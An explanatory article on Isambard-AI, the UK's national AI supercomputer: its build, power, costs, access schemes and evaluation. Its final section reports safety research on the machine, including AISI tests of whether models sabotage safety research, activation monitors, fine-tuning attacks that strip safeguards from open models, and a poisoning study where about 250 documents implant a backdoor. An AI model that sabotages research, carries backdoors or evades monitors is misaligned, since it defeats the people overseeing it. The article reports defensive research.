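# Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer at Bristol

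## From a 2023 government review to a working machine in July 2025

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence (AI) research in Bristol. It contains 5,448 NVIDIA chips and has been the UK's most powerful computer since its full launch on 17 July 2025. The government paid for it, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied it, and the University of Bristol's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs it. It is named after the nineteenth-century engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel.

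The most important chips in such a machine are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does a handful. This suits AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, adjusting the model's internal values (its parameters) and repeating the process. Each GPU in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, but a model with a trillion parameters fills about a thousand gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and training needs several times more for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split a large model and its data across hundreds or thousands of GPUs. These have to exchange results at every step, so the links between the chips are almost as important as the chips themselves.

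Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a government programme that gives researchers, public bodies and smaller companies free use of AI supercomputers. The other original machine is Dawn, in Cambridge, which has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Before these two, the country's largest GPU systems had only a few hundred older GPUs each, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper by the machine's builders, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods.

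### How Bristol came to have a site

Isambard-AI is the fourth machine in the Isambard series. The universities of Bath, Bristol, Cardiff and Exeter began the series in 2016 to find out whether processors based on designs from the British company Arm, like those in most mobile phones, could do serious scientific computing. The first two machines ran in Exeter, in the data centre of the Met Office, the national weather service, but that site was no longer available by the time the group planned Isambard 3. According to slides from the University of Bristol (2024), rented space was expensive and landlords could not accommodate very dense liquid-cooled cabinets, while a new building would cost too much and take too long. The group settled on a modular data centre, a set of factory-made units that hold the computers, power equipment and cooling and are lowered by crane onto a concrete slab.

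The slab went into a car park at the National Composites Centre (NCC), a materials research centre on a science park at the edge of the city. The site had spare power, and planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in central Bristol.

Isambard 3 was a £10 million machine with no GPUs in its main system, small compared with Isambard-AI. But because of it, by the summer of 2023 the university had a site with up to 5 megawatts (MW) available and a few people who already knew how to order a modular data centre. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the computer scientist who led the project, was working with staff who had other jobs across the four universities, and hiring for a dedicated team began only that December.

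In March 2023 an independent panel published *The Future of Compute*, a review that found the UK lacked AI supercomputers for open research and recommended creating the AIRR, with at least 3,000 AI chips. The government responded with a £900 million fund for supercomputing, and at the start of July it asked the operators of existing supercomputers whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, Bristol offered in mid-July to host 3,000 GPUs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held its first call with the university on 18 August, and within a few weeks DSIT asked for a machine as large as the 5 MW power limit would allow. The government announced the award on 13 September. The university ran a quick procurement and gave HPE the contract in mid-October, and HPE and NVIDIA found they could fit 5,448 GPUs within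 the power limit.

So the power available at a particular car park determined the size of the national AI supercomputer, rather than an estimate of how much computing British researchers needed. The IET, a professional body for engineers, dates the government's £225 million investment to the same autumn, when the UK was preparing to host the international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The government's plans for a new AI Safety Institute already relied on the machine.

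### Five megawatts, a car park and twelve months

The designers had fixed limits of 5 MW of power, about 550 square metres of ground, and roughly a year. Most of the technical choices follow from one of these limits.

Power was the first constraint. Five megawatts shared among 5,448 GH200 "Grace Hopper superchips" is about 920 watts each, and that has to cover the network, storage and cooling too. NVIDIA's datasheet (2023) gives the chip a power setting of 450 to 1,000 watts, so the site could never run every chip at the top of its range. The GH200 puts an ordinary processor with 72 Arm cores and an H100 GPU, NVIDIA's best at the time, on a single module. In most servers the two are separate, and moving data between them takes time and electricity. The link between them on the GH200 carries 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, and by NVIDIA's figures it uses about a fifth of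 the energy per bit of the usual connection.

The machine's basic unit is a node of four superchips, with 864 gigabytes of memory that programs can treat as one pool. Each superchip has its own card connecting it to Slingshot, HPE's network, at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second in each direction. This is much slower than the links inside a node, so programmers try to keep the heaviest data exchanges within nodes.

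HPE delivered the nodes in two phases, the first with 168 superchips and the second with 5,280. They are in separate modular data centres. In 2025, cables for a Slingshot link between the two phases were in place, but BriCS was holding the link in reserve. The usual total of 5,448 superchips therefore combines two machines, and the largest single job could use 5,280.

There was too little space for ordinary racks. A comparable NVIDIA rack of the period held 32 GPUs. HPE's liquid-cooled cabinets hold 440 each, so all of phase 2 fits in 12 cabinets. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes the data hall as only about 12 metres square, although the transformers, pumps and coolers around it take up much more of the car park.

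The modular data centre addressed the third limit. It let builders prepare the ground while one factory made the data centre and another made the computers.

The machine has two storage systems, both built from flash memory. The larger holds about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) and uses Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers. It supplies training data to thousands of GPUs and stores checkpoints, the snapshots from which a long training run can restart after a failure. The smaller holds about 3.5 petabytes and can keep different groups' data separate, which matters for medical or commercial work.

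The builders thought the software would be the most unusual part. On a traditional supercomputer, people log in through a text terminal and put jobs in a queue. Many AI researchers learned to work on commercial cloud services and have never done this. On Isambard-AI, they can sign in to a web portal with their university account and open a notebook, a browser page that mixes code with its results. A conventional queueing program finds them a free node in the background. They can also bring their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

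This openness contributed to an outage. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) describes how one user built up about a billion small files. They took up only about 47 terabytes, a fraction of one per cent of the space, but the number of files Lustre can index is fixed when an operator sets it up. The index filled up and the machine went down. The user had not known that the number of files mattered, though an experienced supercomputer user probably would have. The BriCS team concluded that its safeguards had not kept up with a user base that had grown quickly and changed in background.

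### What "21 exaflops" counts

Public descriptions of Isambard-AI nearly always give its speed as 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second. That is a theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is crude but good enough for much AI work, and a GPU can do many more 8-bit calculations a second than precise ones. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion a second for each GH200, and the machine has 5,448 of them, which gives a total of 21.6 exaflops.

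NVIDIA's figure has an asterisk marking it as "With sparsity". Sparsity lets the chip skip half the multiplications when two in every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Developers can prune a model into that pattern, but ordinary training does not produce it. Without sparsity, the datasheet figure is 1,979 trillion operations a second, which gives 10.8 exaflops for the whole machine. Bristol's 2024 slides give both versions side by side, 21 exaflops and 10.4 million trillion operations a second (1,979 trillion times 5,280), without explaining the difference.

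The doubled number also appears in popular comparisons. In its launch announcement, *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, the University of Bristol said that the machine does in one second what the world's population would need 80 years to do. Eight billion people doing one sum a second would complete 20 billion billion sums in 80 years. For most real training, 40 years would be the fairer figure.

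Climate models and other physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. The builders expected around 250 petaflops at this precision (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). On Linpack, the standard test in which a computer solves an enormous set of linear equations, phase 2 reached about 216 petaflops, which ranked 11th in the world in June 2025. This result is a hundredth of the headline figure, and it is the only one of the three figures that was measured rather than calculated by multiplication.

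McIntosh-Smith told eeNews Europe that Isambard-AI could train the latest trillion-parameter models in "two or three weeks". That is reasonable for the many recent models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but it looks far too optimistic for a model that uses all of them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token in the training text. At 10.8 exaflops with no losses, three weeks would be enough to train a model that uses all its trillion parameters on about 3.3 trillion tokens. Real training runs tend to reach half the theoretical speed or less, and developers of large models now train on well over 10 trillion tokens.

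### The schedule and the delay

Phase 1, which is 3% of the machine, was installed quickly. Trucks brought its data centre to the car park in pieces on 11 March 2024, and assembly took 24 hours. On 26 March engineers powered up the computer and repeated the factory tests on all 168 superchips. The first users arrived that summer. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues call the installation the fastest of its kind, "inside 4 months" from signing the contract. By their own dates, though, the signing was in mid-October, a little over five months before 26 March. Four months is the time from the first groundwork in November.

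In April 2024, the plan was for the other 97% to be in full service by the end of that year. Construction began on 3 June 2024, according to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025). The modular data centre arrived in November and the computers in March 2025. BriCS started powering them up in June, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, opened the machine on 17 July. Users who had not been part of the early tests gained access in August. The project took 21 months from contract to launch, although the builders had planned on 12.

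The best account of what went wrong is *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*, by Alam, Moore and colleagues (2025), who built the machine. Some permissions from local authorities took longer than the team had expected. Bringing more than 4 MW of power to the site depended on outside bodies whose timetable did not match the project's. The insurers had requirements nobody had foreseen. The machine stands in a car park instead of the usual secure building, and the team had to redesign both its physical security and its cybersecurity partway through. The slides for the same work, by Alam, Barnes and colleagues (2025), are blunter and include the lines "Never underestimate lawyers" and "Never underestimate insurance".

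It is hard to say how many months each of these added, but the dates suggest that paperwork caused more delay than engineering. More than seven months of a 12-month schedule had passed before work began on the phase 2 site. When the power connection finally went ahead, National Grid engineers laid the cable and built a new substation in three weeks.

The claims of record speed count from different starting points. At the launch the university said "just under 24 months", which roughly fits a start at the July 2023 proposal. A month earlier, the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) gave a figure of under 18 months, which requires a start no earlier than December 2023, after the contract. Gilham and colleagues count from the day the diggers arrived and give about 12 months for building and installation plus two for testing. The university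 compares its speed with the three to five years that a public supercomputer usually takes, and Isambard-AI was faster than that by any of these counts.

Delays still mattered because AI chips quickly become outdated. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that, at an event for the machine, the team stressed that a slow project ends up with hardware that is no longer cutting-edge. The H100 was the best available GPU when Bristol ordered it. By the time Kyle switched the machine on, McIntosh-Smith was already telling reporters what NVIDIA's next generation could do on the same site.

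### Electricity, cooling and waste heat

Liquid cooling saves electricity as well as space. Metal plates sit against the chips, and a mixture of water and antifreeze runs through them in a closed loop. The liquid carries the heat to two large radiators outside, where fans cool it. Emma Rose, the manager of BriCS, said on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's podcast, *Technology Now*, that each radiator uses about 16 kW at full power to remove up to 2 MW of heat. When the outside temperature passes about 19°C, water drips over the radiators and cools them by evaporation. Alam and colleagues projected that this would happen for about 11% of the year and use up to 3.67 million litres of water at full load, roughly one and a half Olympic swimming pools.

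Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. A site with no overhead would score 1. Bristol's target was under 1.1, and in 2025 the builders projected 1.11 over a whole year. Readings since then have been lower. The control panel showed 1.07 during the podcast visit, and Gilham and colleagues report 1.06 to 1.08. These are the operator's own numbers, and an average over a full year that included a hot summer would be stronger evidence, but the readings agree with one another and Bristol looks likely to meet its target.

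HPE's claim of "up to 90%" less power for cooling depends on the comparison. Rose put older air-cooled systems at a PUE close to 2, meaning they use about as much power for overheads as for computing. Going from 2 to 1.07 cuts the overhead by 93%. Compared with an air-cooled site at 1.5, the cut would be 86%. The university's other construction figure, 72% less carbon than a traditional build, appeared in the launch announcement without a supporting calculation.

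At a steady 5 MW, the machine would use about 44 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, but it does not always draw that much. The panel showed 2.4 MW on the day of the podcast, which would be 21 GWh over a year. National Grid compares the machine's needs to those of 2,000 homes, which is misleading as a guide to yearly use. That comparison works out at 2.5 kilowatts per home, which looks like the peak demand that network engineers plan for. A typical British home uses less than 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so 44 GWh would supply more than 14,000 homes.

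The university describes this electricity as zero-carbon. The claim rests on a contract under which BriCS pays extra for a supply from British wind, solar and hydroelectric sources. The cable runs to an ordinary substation in a Bristol suburb. If the electricity were counted instead at the UK grid average that Bristol used in its 2024 slides, 0.2123 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a year at 5 MW would mean about 9,300 tonnes.

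The claim that Isambard-AI is "4th greenest in the world" needs the most correction. It refers to the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by calculations per watt on Linpack. Phase 1 entered that list in second place in May 2024. It was fourth in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025) and again in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026), with 68.8 billion calculations a second per watt. The entry in both lists is "Isambard-AI phase 1", the 168-chip system. The university's launch announcement gave the fourth place to the whole £225 million facility, in the same sentence as a speed ranking that belongs to phase 2, and its anniversary article a year later made much the same claim.

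The full machine is not in the top 100 of either list, probably because nobody submitted a power measurement. Low efficiency is unlikely to be the reason. Even if the machine drew the entire 5 MW during its Linpack run, 216 petaflops would come to 43 billion calculations per second per watt, enough for about 70th place in June 2026. Alps in Switzerland, Shaheen III in Saudi Arabia and Venado in the United States use the same HPE nodes at large scale, and they score between 59 and 62 billion, which puts them between 21st and 30th. A similar score would put Isambard-AI in the twenties, a respectable result for a machine of its size.

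Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, and the site plan includes equipment to recover up to 4 MW of it. According to ITPro, McIntosh-Smith said that waste heat would "soon" warm the NCC next door, and that BriCS was talking to South Gloucestershire Council about supplying homes and businesses. Rose's account after the launch was more cautious. It said that the liquid leaves the computers at about 40°C and a heat pump would have to raise it to about 70°C. The pipes on the Isambard side were ready, but the nearby buildings had nothing to connect them to, so all the heat was going into the air over the car park. *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the University of Bristol's long 2026 description of the machine, has a sustainability section that doesn't mention heat reuse.

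## Who pays, who decides and who gets computing time

The UK government pays for Isambard-AI. Official documents put the cost at £225 million to £350 million, depending mostly on whether they include running costs and the machine in Cambridge.

The University of Bristol's 2024 slides list £211 million for the computer system, £15 million for the site and about £15 million a year for running costs. The first two add up to £226 million, close to the £225 million in most announcements. Running costs over a working life of five to six years bring the total to about £301–316 million, which explains a second figure of "over £300 million".

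Other figures cover Bristol and Cambridge together. The government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2025), describes the AIRR as a £250 million project with investments in the two universities. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for researchers, refers to the two machines as the "first £300 million phase". The guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* forecasts that spending on both will pass about £350 million by 2030, which presumably includes several years of running costs. This forecast is loose, since it stayed the same when the funding body's web pages replaced Dawn with Zenith, a newer Cambridge supercomputer, in October 2026.

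### What an hour costs

Computing time is measured in GPU hours (one GPU for one hour). A year has 8,760 hours, so the machine's 5,448 GPUs can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year. If the machine costs £300 million over five years, each GPU hour costs the public about £1.26. Spread over six years, the same £300 million comes to £1.05 per GPU hour, or £1.10 with the sixth year's running costs added. These are minimum costs because they assume every GPU is always in use. At 80% use, they would be 25% higher.

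The smallest standard award is 10,000 GPU hours, which costs the public £10,500 to £12,600. It equals 0.02% of a year's supply, or the whole machine for just under two hours. Spread over the project's three months, it keeps four or five GPUs running continuously, slightly more than one node. The largest award in 2026 was 1.4 million GPU hours, which costs £1.5 million to £1.8 million. It equals 2.9% of the year's supply, or the whole machine for almost 11 days. Spread over a year, it would keep 160 GPUs running continuously.

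### Who decides

DSIT funded the machine through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and UKRI's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), according to workshop slides by Gilham (2024). During 2026 the programme moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). DSIT was still answering parliamentary questions about it in late April, and by 28 September the official guidance named BIST. The move seems to have changed little for users. One passage of *AI open access call* (2026), the guidance for the year's largest competition, still gives the old department's full name, followed by the new one's initials.

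BriCS runs the machine but controls little of its computing time. *The Isambards*, a set of slides by Williams (2025), lists a 5% share for the University of Bristol, about 2.4 million GPU hours a year. DSIT allocated most of the rest. UKRI runs the competitions, and a joint team from UKRI and DSIT makes the final choices, so the funder, DSIT, also helps choose the projects. In the larger competitions, UKRI and DSIT also reserve the right to pause a project's access to make room for "urgent national requirements". The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, also uses the machine.

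Between 7 and 23 April 2026, DSIT and UKRI took applications for a new user advisory group. UKRI's *AIRR User Advisory Group* describes it as a small panel of experienced researchers and technical staff. Core members serve for two years and meet online three or four times a year, and a wider pool of specialists helps test new services. The group advises on matters such as application procedures, documentation and support, but has no part in choosing projects.

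### The ways in

Before the full machine opened, UKRI looked for pilot projects through its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, a survey of possible users. Almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU hours between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. Phase 1's 168 chips could have supplied about six times as many hours in that period, though others may have used them too.

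More routes to computing time have opened since then. The table is based on the official notices and the change history of the government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) page.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI launch call | University and public-sector research groups | No size published in the call | Closed; ran 30 June to 7 July 2025 |
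| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | 10,000 over three months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 over three months | Open |
| AI for Science | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | 200,000 to 1 million over six months | Closed 21 December 2025 |
| Innovator | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months | Closed 16 January 2026 |
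| AI open access | Universities, companies, public bodies and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or 12 months | Closed 17 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI fund | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million | Probably open |
| University of Bristol | Its own staff | From the university's 5% share | Probably open |

We say "probably" because the evidence is thinner. BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by Sovereign AI* showed the start-up route as open in spring 2026. BriCS documentation recent enough to use the new department's name still lists both that route and the university's own.

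In December 2026, an academic outside Bristol can get 10,000 GPU hours, plus a top-up of 5,000 after using 90% of them. They can apply again, but only for a separate, self-contained project. Anyone who needs 100,000 hours for a single project has to wait for the next large competition, unless they run a start-up that the Sovereign AI fund chooses to support.

The first Sovereign AI call, in summer 2025, was a quick trial while engineers were still testing the full machine. Applicants had eight days to answer 17 questions, and a panel of AI researchers judged proposals in fundamental AI, biology, materials and defence. The later Sovereign AI fund is a £500 million government fund that invests in British start-ups. It first invested in Callosum, which builds software for running AI systems, and gave computing time to six more companies. These included Cosine, which makes a coding assistant,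 and Twig, which designs microbes in automated laboratories, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If all six received the maximum, they would have 6 million GPU hours between them. The 2026 open competition had 8 million GPU hours for everyone else's large projects, from fusion to medical research, which is enough for only five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

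The government has also started to fund computing on machines it doesn't own. In July 2026 it offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each to spend with commercial cloud providers. *Cloud access call* (2026) gave companies a week to apply and provided for a ballot if too many good applications arrived.

### Peer review by competitors, and a lottery

In its larger competitions, the Innovator and open access rounds, UKRI had applicants review one another's proposals. It first checked that each proposal was eligible, then sent every applicant about five others to score. UKRI disqualified the application of anyone who missed the reviewing deadline. To remove any incentive to mark down rivals, it divided applicants into pools so that the scores they gave could not affect their own proposal's ranking.

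The scores put each proposal in one of three tiers. The top tier gets time first, then the middle tier until the budget runs out, and UKRI can draw lots within a tier when there are more good proposals than hours. This system is sensible because reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones much more reliably than they can rank the strong ones, but a research group with excellent reviews can still get no time. The AI for Science round used the same tiers and lottery, but two independent specialists reviewed each proposal, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*.

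UKRI also expects applicants for the Innovator route to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award, according to its notice *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. Those who had not would get only a trial month at first. UKRI would release their remaining hours once they had shown that their software worked at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 hours. The rule makes sense because software that works on four GPUs can fail on four hundred.

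The small routes are simpler, with one member of the joint team reading each application. In its Rapid Access notice, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises a weekly review and access within two weeks. Its Gateway notice, which has the same title, describes a slower process with fortnightly batches, a limited number of hours in each, a wait of about a month and, again, a partial lottery. People who have never used the AIRR get priority.

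### Conditions on users

Every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the UK. Because free computing time counts as a subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a company must also list the full cost of its project, and the computing time can cover only part of that cost. For a small company, the limit is 70% for industrial research and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

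Companies can have to spend a lot of their own money to use "free" computing time. Suppose a small company wins 1.4 million GPU hours and UKRI values them at £1.26 each, or £1.76 million in total. For industrial research, the whole project would have to cost at least £2.52 million, so the company would need to spend about £760,000 of its own money on staff, software and other costs. For experimental development, it would need to spend more than £2.1 million. A university with the same award would have no such requirement.

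Copyright is more disputed, since developers train most language models on text other people wrote. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what contract terms, monitoring or audits prevented users from breaking copyright law on the AIRR machines. Replying for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) said that all users sign binding access agreements, and that training on copyright works in the UK needs a licence unless an exception applies. The host university can investigate a suspected breach and suspend or end access. The answer mentioned no routine monitoring or audit, so enforcement seems to depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it.

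### What early users did

BritLLM, a project led from University College London, was one of the first to use Isambard-AI. It aims to produce open language models for Britain, along with the data needed to train and test them. The intended users are public services such as health and education. Pontus Stenetorp, the computer scientist who leads the project, said at a supercomputing conference in June 2025 that the group had already produced "state-of-the-art, multilingual LLMs" (large language models) on the machine. A year later, the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* said that UK models built on Isambard-AI support languages including Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. It gave no test results, so it is hard to tell how these models compare with commercial ones. It is also unclear whether any public service uses them.

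A smaller project at Bristol Veterinary School, led by Andrew Dowsey, uses video of a herd of 200 dairy cows to train models to recognise slight changes in behaviour that come before visible illness. The main targets are lameness and mastitis, a painful infection of the udder. Dowsey wants to turn the work into a tool that ordinary farms can afford. The university has not said how many cases the models detect or how often they raise a false alarm.

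The rest of the university's first-year list has the same weakness. It includes work on Alzheimer's disease with NHS data and detailed maps of air pollution, but it mostly describes ongoing research rather than the "breakthroughs" promised in the article's title. This isn't evidence of failure, because one year is a short time to train a model, test it and publish the results.

### The official evaluation

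In February 2025 the government gave London Economics, a consultancy, a £265,000 contract to find out whether the AIRR had improved access to computing and led to more science, better skills, wider use of AI and safer AI. The contract ran until the end of March 2026, and BIST published the evaluation in November 2026.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants' conclusions were favourable. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", which is fair by the standards of government projects, although Isambard-AI opened nine months later than its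 builders had planned.

The survey is weak evidence for the larger claims. Respondents were judging the value of computing time they had received for free, and they have an interest in the programme continuing. Researchers whom UKRI turned down, or who never applied, might have given different answers about the effort involved. The survey also can't show what users would have done without the AIRR. Some might have rented GPUs or used a university cluster and produced much the same work. Salmon gives no sample size or response rate, and "new innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a drug candidate to a script. The full Isambard-AI had been open to general users for less than eight months when the contract ended, which is too short a time to judge its scientific output.

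Sources give different numbers of projects because they count different things. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in February 2026, reports that more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January (Narayan, 2026). The evaluation's figure of 414 covers only university projects, on Isambard-AI and Dawn combined, during the period it studied. The University of Bristol counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users over the first full year, including companies and public bodies. These figures are compatible because many awards last three months and others six, so a machine with 350 projects at any one time could easily host 1,000 in a year.

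The sources appear to conflict on demand. London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet its users' needs in the period studied, but the university wrote in summer 2026 that "every call for access" was oversubscribed. These statements can both be true, because UKRI decides in advance how much computing time each competition offers. The Innovator round offered 2 million GPU hours across two machines, about 4% of what Isambard-AI alone can supply in a year, so applicants could easily ask for more than that while GPUs stood idle. The university was also preparing the next phase of the facility when it made its statement, and reporting high demand is useful at that stage. The share of GPU hours used each month would be much better evidence than either statement, but neither the university's article nor Salmon's gives it.

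Demand seems to have grown during 2026. Gateway, the route for beginners, now rations its hours by lottery. The evaluation ends with a warning that demand is already starting to look "constrained by system capacity", mainly because of the time going to start-ups through Sovereign AI.

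## AI safety research on the machine, 2023 to 2026

At the start of November 2023, the UK Government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, an AI safety team it had announced that spring, priority access to Isambard-AI and the supercomputer in Cambridge. A day later the taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), and the government repeated the promise in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

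The government described the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) access to Isambard-AI most fully in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper it presented to Parliament. The paper offers the institute "priority access to state-of-the-art compute provided by the AI Research Resource" and names Isambard-AI as part of that resource. The government didn't say how many GPU hours or what share of the machine this meant, or what would happen to other users' jobs when AISI wanted to run its own.

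The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a much larger promise on its website, which advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". That figure isn't in the 2023 paper. Bristol and Cambridge account for roughly £300 million of it, so most of the money must be for other machines. These almost certainly include the exascale computer planned for Edinburgh, which the government cancelled in 2024 and later revived. From 2023 to 2026, AISI's priority access in practice meant access to the AIRR machines.

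There is less evidence of what AISI did with this access. When phase 1 opened in May 2024, Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* listed AISI among the organisations that would use it from that month. Two years later, the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* included two AISI projects in its ten examples from the first year, one of them a collaboration with an outside research group. The government does not appear to have published AISI's share of the machine, and the university's anniversary articles give only totals for all users.

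### Which safety work needs a supercomputer

AISI is best known for testing other organisations' models, and most of that work needs very few GPUs. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a simulated AI company, as research assistants, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models are closed, so what AISI could learn depended on the access the companies gave. Anthropic let it test an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release and read the full written reasoning of all three Anthropic models. AISI could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, and more computing power at Bristol would not have made that possible.

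Researchers who study a model's internal workings need a copy of the model and GPUs to run it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) examines tools that monitor a model's internal activity. One of its authors received a grant of time on Isambard-AI for this kind of work.

Isambard-AI matters most for research on how training shapes a model's behaviour. To find out whether stories about deceitful robots make a language model more deceitful, for example, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in those stories, and usually several more to rule out other explanations. Testing a finished commercial model isn't enough, because nobody outside the company can remove the stories and retrain it.

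### What a million GPU hours can train

The largest awards on the machine are around a million GPU hours. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so at that rate one of these awards would allow about 1.4 × 10^24 calculations.

That would be enough computing to train a model with 110 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens, using the rule of six calculations per parameter per token. This assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a well-known recipe for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing. Developers now often train smaller models on much more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. The same award would be enough to train a model of about 16 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

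Both are useful research models, but they are far from the frontier. Leading companies rarely publish how much computing went into their newest models, so one yardstick is California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That is about 70 times what a million GPU hours provides. All 5,280 phase 2 chips, working on nothing else, would need about 18 months to perform that many calculations.

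For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model. That is 32% of the chip's theoretical speed, which suggests that an estimate of 40% is slightly generous. At Isambard-AI's public cost of £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU-hour, each model would cost £21,000 to £25,000, and a million GPU-hours would be enough to train 50. For safety research, 50 small models that differ in known ways are often more useful than one large one.

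The University of Bristol says Pleiades 2, a medical model from the company Prima Mente, has 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens, and mentions an award of a million GPU hours. By the same arithmetic, training would take about 33 million GPU hours if the model used all its parameters for every token, or 70% of what the machine can supply in a year. The figures are consistent only if the model uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, or if the company didn't train on all 80 trillion tokens or used a lot of computing from elsewhere.

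### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Companies that release a model's parameters for anyone to download can't take them back or stop people from training the model further. Most safeguards are added at the end of training, and attackers can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of extra training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works better to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Seven of the ten authors worked at AISI and the others at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

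The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The stricter filter discarded any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. To measure what the models knew, the researchers used an existing multiple-choice test of relevant but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

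The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them further, for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times longer than models with the best previous defences.

The protection still had a large gap, because a filtered model could use an answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing one. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such topics, helped with this, but no defence they tried held up against extra training combined with a helpful passage. Each training attack also took only 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. The researchers argue that good training material would be harder to get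 than computing time, since the harmless test and its documents alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues credit "the Isambard compute cluster" only with the attacks in this study, at 34 GPU hours each, and the main training seems to have happened elsewhere. They probably used Isambard-AI, but the acknowledgment doesn't settle it. They thank the Met Office, which housed the first two Isambard machines, and describe the GPUs as H200s, which Isambard-AI doesn't have. "H200" may be a slip for GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI would also be much better suited to the job than the older machines.

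The University of Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, says the machine was used for another AISI study of training data, carried out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study tested how many malicious documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training text to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. According to the university, around 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most people had expected larger models to need more because they train on more text. A DSIT official also discussed the study at the machine's first anniversary.

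### Giving models better examples

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about deception. Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research, a small non-profit in Cambridge, started from one of the *Deep Ignorance* models to investigate whether this text makes models behave worse.

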